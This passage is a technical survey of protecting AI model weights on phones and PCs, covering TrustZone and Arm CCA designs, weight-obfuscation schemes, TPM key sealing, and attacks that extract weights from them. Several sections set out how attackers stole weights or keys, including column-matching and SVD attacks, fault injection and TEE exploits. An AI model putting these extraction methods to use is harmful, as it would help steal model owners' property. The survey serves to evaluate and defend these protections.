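1. The trusted driver stores the job in secure memory and places an empty stand-in for it in the ordinary driver's queue.
2. When the stand-in's turn comes, the ordinary driver offers the NPU to the trusted driver.
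3. The trusted driver uses the TZPC to block the ordinary operating system from the NPU's controls, and directs the NPU's interrupts to the TEE.
4. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
5. It opens the model's secure memory to the NPU, checks that this job is the next one due, and starts it.
6. When the job is done, it closes the secure memory to the NPU and gives the NPU back.

The trusted driver must wait for the ordinary job to finish before opening the secure memory. Otherwise, that job could copy the weights out. The check on the job's number prevents a malicious driver from repeating secure jobs or running them in the wrong order. Either could make the model produce output that reveals something about its weights.

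The ordinary side can still see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each secure job takes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may reveal the model's structure, but not the values of its weights.

### How fast TZ-LLM is

Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 billion to 8 billion weights, on three sets of typical phone tasks. They filled much of the board's memory with other programs to make clearing it as slow as possible.

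| Compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TrustZone version, without the NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model that also loads from flash while computing | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |

Much of the gain over the plain version comes from using the NPU, which alone shortened the wait by up to 87.2 percent. The comparison with the unprotected model is therefore a better measure of how much the security lengthens the wait. A user who would wait 10 seconds without protection would wait between 10.5 and 12.8 seconds with it.

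Medium-length prompts are slowed the most. At 128 tokens, the first token took 22 to 55 percent longer than in the unprotected version. With short prompts, the phone spends most of its time waiting for flash storage, and with long ones it waits for computation. It can do the extra work during these waits, but medium-length prompts leave less time for it.

A phone could also keep an unprotected model in memory all the time. Compared with this setup, TZ-LLM took 8 to 21 percent longer on two of the three sets of tasks. On the third, which had short prompts, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times. Keeping some layers in secure memory reduces this gap but leaves less memory for other apps.

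Other apps also slow down by up to 6.7 percent in a standard benchmark while the kernel moves their pages. The slowdown stops once the model starts generating its reply.

### FlexServe: protecting scattered pages

FlexServe, from the same institute in Shanghai, does not need contiguous memory. It places a small hypervisor under the ordinary operating system. The kernel's page tables still translate addresses, but a second set of tables, controlled by the hypervisor, makes the final translation to physical memory. If the hypervisor removes a page from its tables, the kernel cannot reach that page, wherever it is in memory. The hypervisor also removes the page from the tables that govern DMA, so devices cannot reach it either.

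Wu and colleagues obtained 8 GB of protected memory in 0.57 seconds this way, compared with 6.44 seconds for a contiguous block on the same board. The model still runs as a trusted application under OP-TEE. The ordinary operating system determines when to take memory back, and the trusted application selects which weights to release.

FlexServe reuses the ordinary NPU driver. During a secure job, the hypervisor moves the driver into a sandbox that the rest of the kernel cannot access, and limits the NPU to protected pages. A switch takes 0.21 milliseconds.

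Wang and colleagues had considered a second set of page tables for TZ-LLM but rejected it because the extra translation slows ordinary apps all the time, by 2 percent on average and up to 9.8 percent in their tests, whereas clearing memory slows them only briefly. Wu and colleagues measured a similar average of 2.46 percent, but their system turns the second set of tables off when nobody has used the model for a while. Turning it back on takes about 3 milliseconds, including a check that nobody has altered the hypervisor in the meantime. As Wang and colleagues point out, a system has to erase all protected memory before it turns such tables off. A phone therefore can't keep weights ready for the next request without slowing ordinary apps.

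FlexServe produced the first token 10.05 times as fast on average as a plain TrustZone version, and 2.44 times as fast as an improved version with overlapping steps and NPU access. The improved version resembles TZ-LLM, which Wu and colleagues did not test. FlexServe's advantage depends on how full the memory is. When no other programs occupied memory, clearing a contiguous block was also fast, and FlexServe and the improved version performed about equally.

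### ASGARD: a virtual machine for the model

TZ-LLM and FlexServe run the model inside the phone's TEE, which is a practical drawback for outside developers because phone makers decide which software may run there. In FlexServe, for example, the device vendor has to sign the trusted application.

ASGARD puts the model in a virtual machine on the non-secure side instead. It extends pKVM, a small hypervisor in Android's Linux kernel that can block the rest of the phone from accessing a virtual machine's memory. The model's owner signs the virtual machine's software. When the virtual machine first starts, it identifies itself to the owner with a key from the phone, and the owner sends the model over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine then uses its own key to encrypt the model for storage.

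The virtual machine runs a reduced version of Linux, so the NPU maker's closed-source driver works without changes. The hypervisor gives the NPU to one virtual machine at a time and resets it each time its user changes. Moon and colleagues also turned off the NPU's optional internal memory so that no weights could remain there. Wang and colleagues do not describe a similar step for TZ-LLM.

Running the driver unchanged requires more trusted code. Moon and colleagues added about 2,000 lines to the hypervisor's original 12,000, mainly to control the NPU's access to memory. They reduced the virtual machine's software from 28 MB to 17.4 MB, but this is still much larger than the TEE operating systems of two older phones, which took up 1.5 MB on the Google Pixel XL and 0.21 MB on the Samsung Galaxy S7.

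The protection slowed models only slightly in Moon and colleagues' tests on a real Rockchip chip. MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition model, took 2.01 percent longer than without protection. A small text generator was 33.88 percent slower at first, because the NPU repeatedly handed operations it did not support back to the processor. Each handover forced the processor to leave the virtual machine and return. The researchers grouped these operations, which cut the number of exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26 percent.

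The test virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory, so these results do not show how ASGARD would handle a language model of several gigabytes.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm has designed newer hardware, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), that does not have TrustZone's memory limits. CCA adds two states to TrustZone's two. One is for realms, which are virtual machines that the hypervisor manages but cannot read. The other is for the monitor, which no longer shares a state with the TEE's software.

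*Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes a table that records which of the four states each page of memory belongs to. Only the monitor can change the table. The hardware keeps the states apart by checking every memory access against this table, including accesses from devices. The monitor can move a page from one state to another while the system is running, so the memory does not have to be contiguous. Arm also uses this method for TrustZone, under the name Dynamic TrustZone, so that trusted applications can use large amounts of memory without reserving it permanently.

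CCA also prevents the TEE's software, which runs in the secure state, from reading a realm. On older chips, that software can read everything, including ASGARD's virtual machine.

Tests of CCA with AI models are still early. Abdollahi and colleagues had no chip with CCA, so they used Arm's simulator and counted the instructions that eight models needed. The models needed 17 to 22 percent more instructions in a realm than in an ordinary virtual machine. The largest, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights, needed 97.4 billion instructions per request in a realm and 81.9 billion outside it. Most of the difference comes from interrupts, which pass through an extra layer of software when leaving a realm. The simulator does not model caches or memory delays accurately, so Abdollahi and colleagues warn that results on real hardware may differ.

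They also had no accelerator. A later addition to CCA lets a realm check a device's identity and software and then use it directly, but according to Mordaunt, Linux developers were still adding support for this in July 2026. Arm says Fujitsu has designed a server processor, MONAKA, that combines realms with accelerators. Wang and colleagues noted in their 2026 paper that phones did not yet have such hardware.

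| Design | Memory | Accelerator | Software it trusts | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | One or two contiguous regions that grow and shrink | NPU, through a 1,000-line trusted driver | Monitor, the TEE's operating system, llama.cpp, the small driver | Development board, up to 8 billion weights |
| FlexServe | Any pages | NPU, through the ordinary driver in a sandbox | Everything on the secure side, plus a 4,500-line monitor and hypervisor | Development board, up to 8 billion weights |
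| ASGARD | Any pages, in a virtual machine | NPU, through the maker's own driver | Everything on the secure side, the hypervisor, a small Linux system | Phone-class chip, small models |
| CCA realm | Any pages, in a virtual machine | None in the test | Monitor, realm manager, the virtual machine's software | Simulator, up to 1.1 billion weights |

TZ-LLM and FlexServe show that a phone-class chip can run a protected language model at a tolerable speed. Some other designs save secure memory by leaving part of the model outside the TEE, which raises the separate question of how much an attacker could learn from that part.

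### Plaintext in the memory chips

TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so the memory chips hold the decrypted weights while TZ-LLM is running. Someone with physical access to the phone could read the weights by tapping the connection to the chips or by using a cold-boot attack, which reads memory chips soon after the power goes off, before their contents fade.

FlexServe, TZ-LLM and ASGARD exclude such physical attacks from their threat models. This leaves a significant gap for a company that wants to protect its model from its own customers, although the attack requires equipment and skill. Arm advises designers to consider which secrets they can keep in memory on the processor chip, which is harder to read but expensive. That memory can hold a key but is too small for a language model. CCA closes part of the gap by encrypting the memory of realms.

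### Neighbours on the secure side

The secure side of a phone usually runs several trusted applications, such as those that handle fingerprints, payments and copy-protected video. A flaw in any of them gives an attacker a way into the secure side, where the model also runs.

TZ-LLM does not trust the other applications in the TEE. The TEE's operating system keeps each trusted application in its own memory, as an ordinary kernel does with apps, so a compromised one would have to break the operating system to reach the weights. TZ-LLM adds only about 100 lines of code to that system's 17,000 and gives its NPU driver no special privileges. FlexServe and ASGARD, however, trust all the software on the secure side. Their hypervisors keep out Android, but not a trusted application that has taken over the TEE.

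### Serious flaws in vendors' code

Attackers have taken over phone TEEs. Abdollahi and colleagues cite a 2020 review by David Cerdeira and colleagues that found critical vulnerabilities in TrustZone systems from several large vendors. Attackers used a different method in each of three well-known cases.

In 2016 the security researcher Gal Beniamini published an attack on phones with Qualcomm processors. He entered the TEE through a flaw in a trusted application for copy-protected video and used another flaw to take over the TEE's operating system. He then extracted the key that protected Android's disk encryption. Google distributed patches for both flaws that year. But Beniamini warned that an attacker might be able to reinstall the older software on a patched phone and repeat the attack.

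Researchers at Tel Aviv University found a different mistake in Samsung's Galaxy phones, which they described in 2022. A trusted application encrypted apps' keys and stored them in ordinary flash, much as TZ-LLM stores its model key. The encryption combined each key with a pad, as SecNPU does with weights, and the pad must be different every time. The pad depended partly on a starting value, and the trusted application let the ordinary side choose it. An attacker could therefore have two keys encrypted with the same pad, which then cancels out:

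ciphertext 1 XOR ciphertext 2 = key 1 XOR key 2

An attacker who supplied the first key could calculate the second. Samsung's first patch, in 2021, stopped the ordinary side from choosing the starting value. A second patch removed an old storage format that had left newer phones open to the same attack.

In the third case, in 2017, researchers at Columbia University extracted an encryption key from the TEE of a Nexus 6 phone without relying on a mistake in the TEE's code. They used the phone's ordinary kernel to push the processor's clock speed and voltage beyond safe limits, which caused errors in the TEE's calculations, and worked out the key from the faulty results. They called the attack CLKSCREW and proposed that the hardware should enforce safe limits. TZ-LLM and ASGARD both leave control of the NPU's clock to the ordinary side. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could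 slow the NPU down to make side channels easier to read, but they did not test this.

Patches protect phone users better than they protect the owner of an AI model. Most users want secure phones and install updates, but someone who wants to steal a model can buy an old phone with a known flaw and never update it. The model's owner therefore has to withhold the decryption key from phones with outdated software, and each phone has to block anyone from reinstalling an old version once the phone has the key.

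## Can part of a model run outside the trusted hardware without giving it away?

TZ-LLM and FlexServe run the whole model inside the TEE, but this requires changing the phone's system software. Most TEEs offer little memory and no accelerator, so many designers keep only a small part of the work inside and send the rest to the ordinary GPU, where an attacker can watch it.

A neural network suits this division because nearly all its weights are in large matrix multiplications, which a GPU does quickly. The TEE can do the small steps between them, which have few or no weights. One such step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But the GPU needs the weights in some usable form, and an attacker who controls the operating system can read whatever the GPU reads.

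Some designs keep the most valuable weights in the TEE and expose the rest. Others disguise all the weights before sending them outside. Attacks on both usually start from a public model that anyone can download. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning, which means training a public model further on their own data, so the private weights differ only slightly from the public ones.

### Keeping some layers inside

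DarkneTZ, a 2020 design by Mo and colleagues, keeps the last layers in the TEE and runs the earlier ones in the open. The last layers turn what the network has detected into a decision, such as a diagnosis, so they seem the most important ones to hide. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, describe how an attacker can rebuild them:

1. The attacker finds a public model with the same architecture, ideally the one that the owner started from.
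2. The attacker copies the exposed private weights into it. The hidden layers keep their public weights.
3. The attacker asks the private model to label a few examples, at most 1 percent as many as the owner used for training.
4. The attacker trains the patched model on these labels.

The paper gives the hypothetical example of a private model that is 90 percent accurate. If the TEE hid the whole model, an attacker using the public model and the labels might still build a copy that is 60 percent accurate. If the TEE hid only the wrong part, the copy might reach 85 percent.

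TensorShield therefore hides the weight matrices that would help an attacker most. Each matrix's score combines how much it contributed to reducing the model's errors during training with how far the private model's attention (the parts of an image that influence its decision) has moved from the public model's. An essential matrix can still score low if the attacker can download something almost as good. The owner then simulates the theft and hides enough matrices to keep the stolen copy's result within about one percentage point of what it would be with everything hidden.

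In tests on two hardware platforms, TensorShield was on average 5.85 times as fast as designs that protect every layer. Compared with designs such as DarkneTZ, it reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by 28.54 percent on average. These results depend on the attack that the owner simulates, and a better attack might extract more from the same exposed weights. TensorShield also disguises some of the valuable matrices and puts them outside the TEE when that is faster, so part of its security depends on the disguise.

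TEESlice, which Ziqi Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, does not expose any private weights. The owner leaves a public model outside the TEE and trains small private additions, called slices, that run inside the TEE. But the owner has to retrain the model, which can raise or lower its accuracy. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on a standard set of small images. TEESlice raised the accuracy of the AlexNet network from 82.18 to 84.72 percent but lowered that of ResNet-18 from 95.27 to 93.45 percent.

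### Hiding a matrix by multiplying it

A disguise lets the GPU do the multiplication without seeing the real weights. Suppose a layer has the input x = (1, 2) and the weights

W = [3 1; 2 4],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The correct output is xW = (7, 9).

The TEE picks a secret matrix A = [1 1; 1 2] and gives the GPU only the product:

WA = [4 5; 6 10].

The GPU computes x × WA = (16, 25) and returns it. The TEE then multiplies this by the inverse of A, A⁻¹ = [2 −1; −1 1], and gets (7, 9).

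The attacker sees WA but cannot work out W without knowing A. The TEE also has to keep the true output secret, because someone who collected enough inputs with their true outputs could solve for W.

The last step takes too much computation. If W and A both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying by A⁻¹ takes a million multiplications per input, as many as multiplying by W, so the TEE saves no work by handing off the layer. Most designs therefore disguise W more simply, by multiplying each column by a secret number and shuffling the columns. The TEE can undo this with 1,000 divisions and some reordering.

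### How a public model gives the disguise away

The simple disguise changes every number in the matrix but leaves a recognisable pattern. In the example, the columns of W are (3, 2) and (1, 4). If the TEE multiplies them by 2 and 3 and swaps them, the GPU receives (3, 12) and (6, 4). Drawn as arrows, (6, 4) and (3, 2) point in the same direction, though (6, 4) is twice as long.

Suppose the matching columns in the public model are (3.1, 1.9) and (0.9, 4.1). An attacker can compare columns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two columns point in the same direction. The disguised column (6, 4) scores 0.999 with the first public column and only 0.72 with the second, so the attacker knows it matches the first. Real columns have hundreds of entries, which makes a false match much less likely.

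Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows* (2025), turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. They tested it against five methods of disguising weights, using four language models and seven datasets. It recovered the private weights with over 98 percent accuracy, and the stolen models worked about as well as unprotected copies.

They also proposed a fix, ArrowCloak, which adds a different amount of one secret vector v to each column before shuffling:

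disguised column = p × original column + q × v

The numbers p and q are different for each column, so the arrows no longer point in their original directions. The TEE can remove v from the result with little extra arithmetic. On a processor with Intel's SGX, a TEE for PCs and servers, ArrowCloak reduced the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model inside the TEE.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared, by showing that the shared vector is itself a weakness. Because v is in every disguised column, the columns vary most in its direction, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds it. In the paper's tests, the estimated direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. The attacker removes this direction from both the public and the disguised columns,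 matches what is left, and then estimates p and q.

The attack doesn't need labels or queries to the private model. Across six combinations of model and task, it returned 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns to their original positions. The three rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals in 94.39 to 99.54 percent of cases. Attacking BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, took less than 12 seconds.

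*Game of Arrows* argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving "learning with errors", a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. It rewrites ArrowCloak to look like learning with errors, but it needed to show that anyone who broke ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

Using more secret vectors makes the model harder to copy. With 512 of them, the rebuilt BERT agreed with the original only 48 percent of the time on a task with two possible answers, but the TEE would be doing as much arithmetic as if it ran the multiplications itself.

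The attack also fails without the right public model. When Liu and colleagues tried an independently trained GPT-2 model, they matched only 0.09 percent of the columns. A company that trains its model from scratch and never publishes an early version is therefore much safer from this method.

### One attack on five disguises

A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published disguises use only four operations. They scale columns, shuffle them, change a few individual weights, or add a matrix built from a few vectors. None of these fully hides the directions of the original columns.

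Their attack, Collapse, reverses all four. The attacker has the public model, several disguised versions of the same weights, and labelled examples amounting to at most 1 percent of the training data. The team tested it on four models with up to 1.54 billion weights:

| Disguise | What it does to the weights | Average accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 90.5% |
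| LoRO | Adds a matrix built from a few vectors | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales columns | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles columns | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, adds a shared vector and shuffles | 90.3% |
| No disguise | – | 91.1% |
| Weights fully hidden | – | 62.5% |

These figures come from single runs, but the gap between 90 and 62.5 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The disguises gave almost no protection in these tests.

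Several designs regularly change the secret they use to disguise the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues found that this can weaken the protection. Each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and comparing the versions helps separate the weights from the disguise.

They propose a stronger disguise that mixes both the rows and the columns. Collapse did no better against it, on average, than an attacker who could not see the weights. But they tested only the existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and do not claim to have proved that the disguise is secure.

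The disguises are also slower than the amount of arithmetic suggests. In the team's prototype, running one block of BERT with ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, including 6 for the GPU's calculations. Most of the rest went to moving data between the TEE and the GPU and undoing the disguise. The prototype was written partly in Python, so a finished product would probably be faster.

*MirageNet* (2026) describes a newer disguise for image models, which adds decoys to the weights and is meant to remove the weights' resemblance to public models. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested it.

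### Amulet: leaving the disguise on

Amulet uses full random matrices, like A in the example, but avoids the cost of undoing them in the TEE after every layer. The next layer's weights do this instead. If the next layer has the weights V, the TEE prepares the product A⁻¹VB, where B is another secret matrix, and gives it to the GPU. The GPU then computes

(16, 25) × A⁻¹VB = (7, 9) × VB.

A⁻¹ cancels A, but the GPU never handles A⁻¹ separately, so the true output (7, 9) does not appear in the GPU's memory. The TEE disguises the input at the start and removes the last disguise at the end, so data crosses between the TEE and the GPU only twice per request, however many layers the model has.

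Applying ReLU to numbers that have been mixed together gives the wrong result, so Amulet temporarily replaces the mixing with shuffling and multiplication by positive numbers. ReLU still works after these changes because, for example, tripling a number before ReLU gives the same result as tripling it afterwards. The GPU does all of this with matrices that the TEE has prepared.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Nvidia GPU. It took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the same GPU, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything inside the TEE. The protected models gave the same classifications as the unprotected ones.

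### Does Amulet reveal nothing about the weights?

Mao and colleagues present proofs that everything the attacker sees has zero mutual information with the weights, so an attacker who watches any number of requests should learn nothing about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. The proofs assume that the TEE leaks nothing, so they don't cover theft through encrypted memory traffic. They also assume that the secret matrices are uniformly random and independent of each other, and that the TEE prepares new masks for every request.

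The proofs rely mainly on the claim that any candidate for the original weights could produce the disguised weights, given the right secret matrices. Even where this holds, it shows only that the attacker cannot rule out any candidate. For the attacker to learn nothing, every candidate would also have to be equally likely to produce what the attacker sees, and Amulet's equations do not meet this condition.

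For example, large disguised weights suggest large original ones, because Amulet draws the entries of its secret matrices from between −1 and 1, and doubling every original weight would double every disguised one.

A more serious leak is in the attention layers of language models, which combine information from different words. Amulet disguises two of their matrices as N⁻¹W₁S and S⁻¹W₂N, using the same secret matrix N on both outer sides. An attacker can multiply the two together, which cancels S:

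N⁻¹W₁S × S⁻¹W₂N = N⁻¹(W₁W₂)N

Whatever N is, the result has the same diagonal sum and eigenvalues as W₁W₂, so the attacker learns exact facts about the private weights. The proof for these layers does not cover this case because it assumes that the matrices on the two sides are independent.

Another leak comes from GELU, which many language models use instead of ReLU. Scaling GELU's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor, so Amulet has to include the true values among the numbers that the GPU processes. These values are shuffled, but an attacker can still learn something from them.

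None of these leaks reveals the weights directly, and using them in an attack could be difficult. But they contradict the claim that Amulet leaks no information, so its security remains unproven. No attack on Amulet appears to have been published by early December 2026, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested it.

### The cost of fresh masks

Amulet's speed figures leave out the masks that the TEE has to prepare for each request. This takes 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 but 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues suggest doing it while the device is idle. That works for occasional classifications, which is what they tested. A language model that writes text runs once for every token, so if each run needed new masks, a reply of 100 tokens would require

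100 × 0.72 seconds = 72 seconds

of preparation.

Reusing masks would save this time but is dangerous, as Samsung's repeated pads showed. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit reused noise to obtain a protected language model, even if the TEE has no flaws.

Amulet also needs extra storage, mostly for the steps between the multiplications. ResNet-18 grows by 32 percent, from 42.73 to 56.39 MB, while the much deeper ResNet-152 roughly triples, from 222.75 to 676.70 MB.

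Masking takes a lot of memory and computing time on servers too. MOSAIC, a design from July 2026, uses one trusted GPU and sends masked weights to untrusted ones. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of MOSAIC on a large language model. The masked weights took up about 290 GB and needed three untrusted GPUs, which spent 479 milliseconds on each token. That limits the model to about two tokens per second.

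### Quantised models and retraining

Language models on phones are usually quantised, meaning they store each weight as a small whole number to save memory. DarkneTZ leaves the weights unchanged, so in principle it can work with quantised models. TensorShield can too, if it keeps all the matrices it protects inside the TEE instead of disguising some of them. Neither design requires the owner to retrain the model, but TensorShield needs data from the original training to calculate its scores.

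TSQP is designed for quantised models. It requires extra work from the owner, who has to train a version of the weights that is less similar to the public model. It also lowers accuracy slightly, from 95.27 to 94.75 percent for ResNet-18 in the comparison by Mao and colleagues. TSQP is one of the five disguises that Collapse defeated.

Amulet works on trained models without retraining, but its tests used floating-point numbers. Multiplying 4-bit integer weights by random fractions produces values that no longer fit in 4 bits, and rounding them would introduce errors. Even at 16 bits per weight, a disguised Llama-3-8B would need 16 GB instead of 4 GB, and 16 GB is all the memory the OnePlus 12 has.

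## What does a security chip protect when the model does not fit inside it?

The small security chips in many computers and phones have no room for an AI model, but a company can use one to ensure that an encrypted model can be decrypted only on a particular device, or only when particular software is running. Once the model is decrypted, something else has to protect the weights.

### Chips that keep keys

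A trusted platform module (TPM) is the usual security chip in PCs and servers. Its designers wanted it to add no more than about a dollar to the price of a PC, so it is simple and slow, and it acts only when software sends it a command. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting applications, a TPM generates keys, signs data and stores measurements, and its private keys never leave it. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others, called firmware TPMs, are programs running on a small processor inside the main processor or its supporting chips.

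In phones, a secure element does similar work, and Android apps can use one through a feature called StrongBox. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) explains that a StrongBox chip has to pass an independent security evaluation. Google's compatibility rules also require the chip to have its own processor and share no cache or DRAM with the main one, a stricter separation than in Apple's Secure Enclave.

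StrongBox has so little memory that it keeps apps' keys outside the chip. It encrypts each key with another key derived from a master key in the hardware. Android then stores the encrypted key as an ordinary file. When an app needs its key, the chip decrypts it internally, uses it and erases the decrypted copy.

Data centres use hardware security modules (HSMs), which are cards or separate boxes that keep keys for many machines. The IBM 4758 was an early one. Some writers use the term more broadly and count a phone's secure element as an HSM.

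All of these chips let software use a key without reading it. An app sends the chip ciphertext and gets the plaintext back. This stops an attacker from copying the key off the device, but not from using it there. According to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*, an attacker who has compromised Android may still be able to use any app's keys on that phone.

### Sealing a model key to known software

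A TPM can restrict a key further by sealing it, which means releasing it only if the computer has started with the expected software. Sealing depends on measured boot. *TPMSpy* (2026), a study of how computers use their TPMs, distinguishes measured boot, which lets any software run but records what ran, from verified boot, which lets only known software run.

The record is in the TPM's platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend it, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with a new measurement:

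new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose Bob's skin cancer program runs on a clinic's PC, and a register starts at 0. If the boot loader has the hash b and the kernel has the hash k, the register ends up as

H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k).

If Alice replaces the boot loader, b changes and so does the final value. She cannot restore the original value with a later measurement, because she would have to find an input that hashes to it.

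Bob can seal his model key to this value as follows:

1. His installer gives the TPM the model key and a policy that lists the expected register values.
2. The TPM encrypts the key so that only this TPM can decrypt it, and binds it to the policy. The PC stores the result on its disk.
3. At the next start, each piece of boot software measures the next one before running it, and the TPM extends its registers.
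4. Bob's program asks the TPM for the key.
5. The TPM compares its registers with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the key and sends it to the main processor. If they don't, it refuses.
6. The main processor decrypts the weights.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, works similarly. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) explains that BitLocker checks two registers. One describes the firmware's secure boot settings. The other must still have its starting value. Windows extends this second register as soon as it has the disk key, so software that runs later cannot get the key from the chip. Bob could use the same method to protect the model's key.

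He also has to choose what to measure. If his policy covers only the boot loader, Alice can run a modified kernel and still get the key. If it also covers the kernel and his own program, every update to them changes the registers, and he has to seal the key again. In either case, the registers record how the computer started, so they still have the right values if Alice exploits a flaw in the kernel later.

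### How long would a chip take to decrypt 8 GB?

Bob could avoid releasing the key if the TPM decrypted the model itself, but TPMs are far too slow for this. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM (TPM 2.0)*, a software library for these chips, comes with speed measurements for several of them. The fastest at decryption, Infineon's SLB9672, managed 84.4 KB per second with AES-256. For the 8 GB version of Llama-3-8B, this gives

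8,000,000 KB ÷ 84.4 KB per second ≈ 94,800 seconds ≈ 26 hours.

Secure elements in phones are no better. Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2026), in *KeyDroid*, published the first thorough measurements of them. On Google's Pixel 8, StrongBox took 15.43 seconds to encrypt 1 MiB, which ordinary software on the same phone did in 0.02 seconds. If decryption takes about as long as encryption, the chips compare like this:

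| Chip | Speed with AES-256 | Time for 8 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLB9672 (TPM) | 84.4 KB/s | 26 hours |
| StrongBox in the Pixel 8 | 68 KB/s | 33 hours |
| STMicro ST33KTPM (TPM) | 40.7 KB/s | 55 hours |
| StrongBox in the Samsung Galaxy S24 | 40 KB/s | 56 hours |
| Microchip ATTPM20 (TPM) | 11.9 KB/s | 7.8 days |
| Infineon SLB9673 (TPM, on a slow connection) | 3.9 KB/s | 24 days |

Some TPMs cannot encrypt bulk data at all. Firmware TPMs are faster because they run on better processors, but they are still too slow to process the whole model. The fastest TPM in SiSoftware's *What is a Crypto-Processor (TPM)?* hashed 852 kB per second, and at that rate it would take 2.6 hours just to hash the model.

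Decrypting a key is much less work for the chip than decrypting the whole model. The SLB9672 can decrypt a 32-byte model key with one RSA private-key operation, which takes 0.08 seconds. The main processor can then use that key to decrypt the weights quickly. TZ-LLM's test board decrypted 8 GB in 0.9 seconds. Every practical design therefore uses envelope encryption, in which the chip decrypts only the model key.

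Developers can easily miss how long a security chip takes to decrypt a whole model. *End-to-End Android On-Device AI Model Security*, a blog post by the app developer xckevin, recommends StrongBox for protecting a model, and its sample code appears to encrypt the whole file with the StrongBox key. On a Pixel 8, a 100 MB model encrypted this way would take about 25 minutes to open.

### A safe key and exposed weights

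The chip never releases its own key, but the model is encrypted with a separate key that reaches the main processor. Alice can steal the model key there if she controls the operating system. Anyone who has the encrypted file can decrypt it with that 32-byte key, so she doesn't need to copy 8 GB of plaintext. Bob can limit the damage by encrypting the model with a different key for each device, but the plaintext is the same on all of them.

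Alice can also ignore the keys and copy the decrypted model from the app with Frida, as xckevin acknowledges.

The chip protects the model from someone who has only the storage, such as a thief who removes the disk from the clinic's PC or copies the encrypted files from a phone's backup. Sealing also stops someone who starts the PC with a different operating system to read the model. But a person who can log in to the intended system with full rights passes every check the chip makes.

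### Decrypting in TrustZone and running outside it

Thistle, a company that makes security software for embedded devices, sells a design that protects the decryption step as well as the key. It is meant for devices with Arm processors, and works in four steps:

1. An ordinary loading program passes the encrypted model to a trusted application in TrustZone.
2. The trusted application decrypts the model with a key from the TEE's own storage.
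3. The plaintext goes into a buffer in the ordinary kernel's memory.
4. A kernel module lets a program read the buffer only if the program has a valid signature. To that program, the buffer looks like a normal file.

The model key stays in TrustZone, and the loading program never handles the plaintext. Because the model runs in an ordinary program, it doesn't have to fit in the TEE's small memory, and the program can use the device's accelerators as usual.

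The drawback is that the ordinary kernel becomes part of the trusted computing base, because it holds the weights and controls which programs can read them. Thistle says that an attacker with high privileges can bypass the signature check unless the rest of the system is locked down. The kernel must hide its memory even from administrators, prevent programs from inspecting each other, and accept only signed modules. The device must also check its boot software and system files for changes. Blocking inspection between programs matters because an approved program may copy weights from the buffer into its own memory, where the kernel module no longer protects them.

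These settings can stop an administrator, but not someone who finds a serious flaw in the kernel. The comparison with the other designs looks like this:

| Design | Copies only the storage | Has administrator rights | Has taken over the kernel | Reads the memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key sealed in a TPM | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Model key protected by StrongBox | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
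| Thistle | Stopped | Stopped, if every setting is in place | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Whole model in TrustZone (TZ-LLM) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |

A company could combine the first and third rows on a PC. The TPM would release the model key only to a kernel with the strict settings, and the kernel would then protect the weights. This is probably the best protection on a machine without a TEE large enough for the model. It suits a device that the company manages, such as a camera or a factory robot, better than a customer's own computer, where the customer expects to have administrator rights.

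### Locks on the weights and licences for one device

Some researchers have tried to make a stolen model useless without a key. Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt each weight separately. A master key generates a small key for every weight, and the lock combines the two:

locked weight = S(weight XOR small key)

S is a substitution table from AES that replaces each byte with another. The program needs the master key to unlock the weights again for every request. In tests on three small image models, the largest with 1.25 million weights, a wrong key reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. An attacker with a tenth of the training data could not repair the locked model by training it further.

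The lock is weaker than full AES encryption. The table S is public, so anyone who knows one original weight can calculate its small key:

small key = S⁻¹(locked weight) XOR weight

In the standard AES-128 key schedule, anyone who has four neighbouring 32-bit keys can work out all the others. An attacker might know four weights if the owner fine-tuned a public model and left one layer unchanged.

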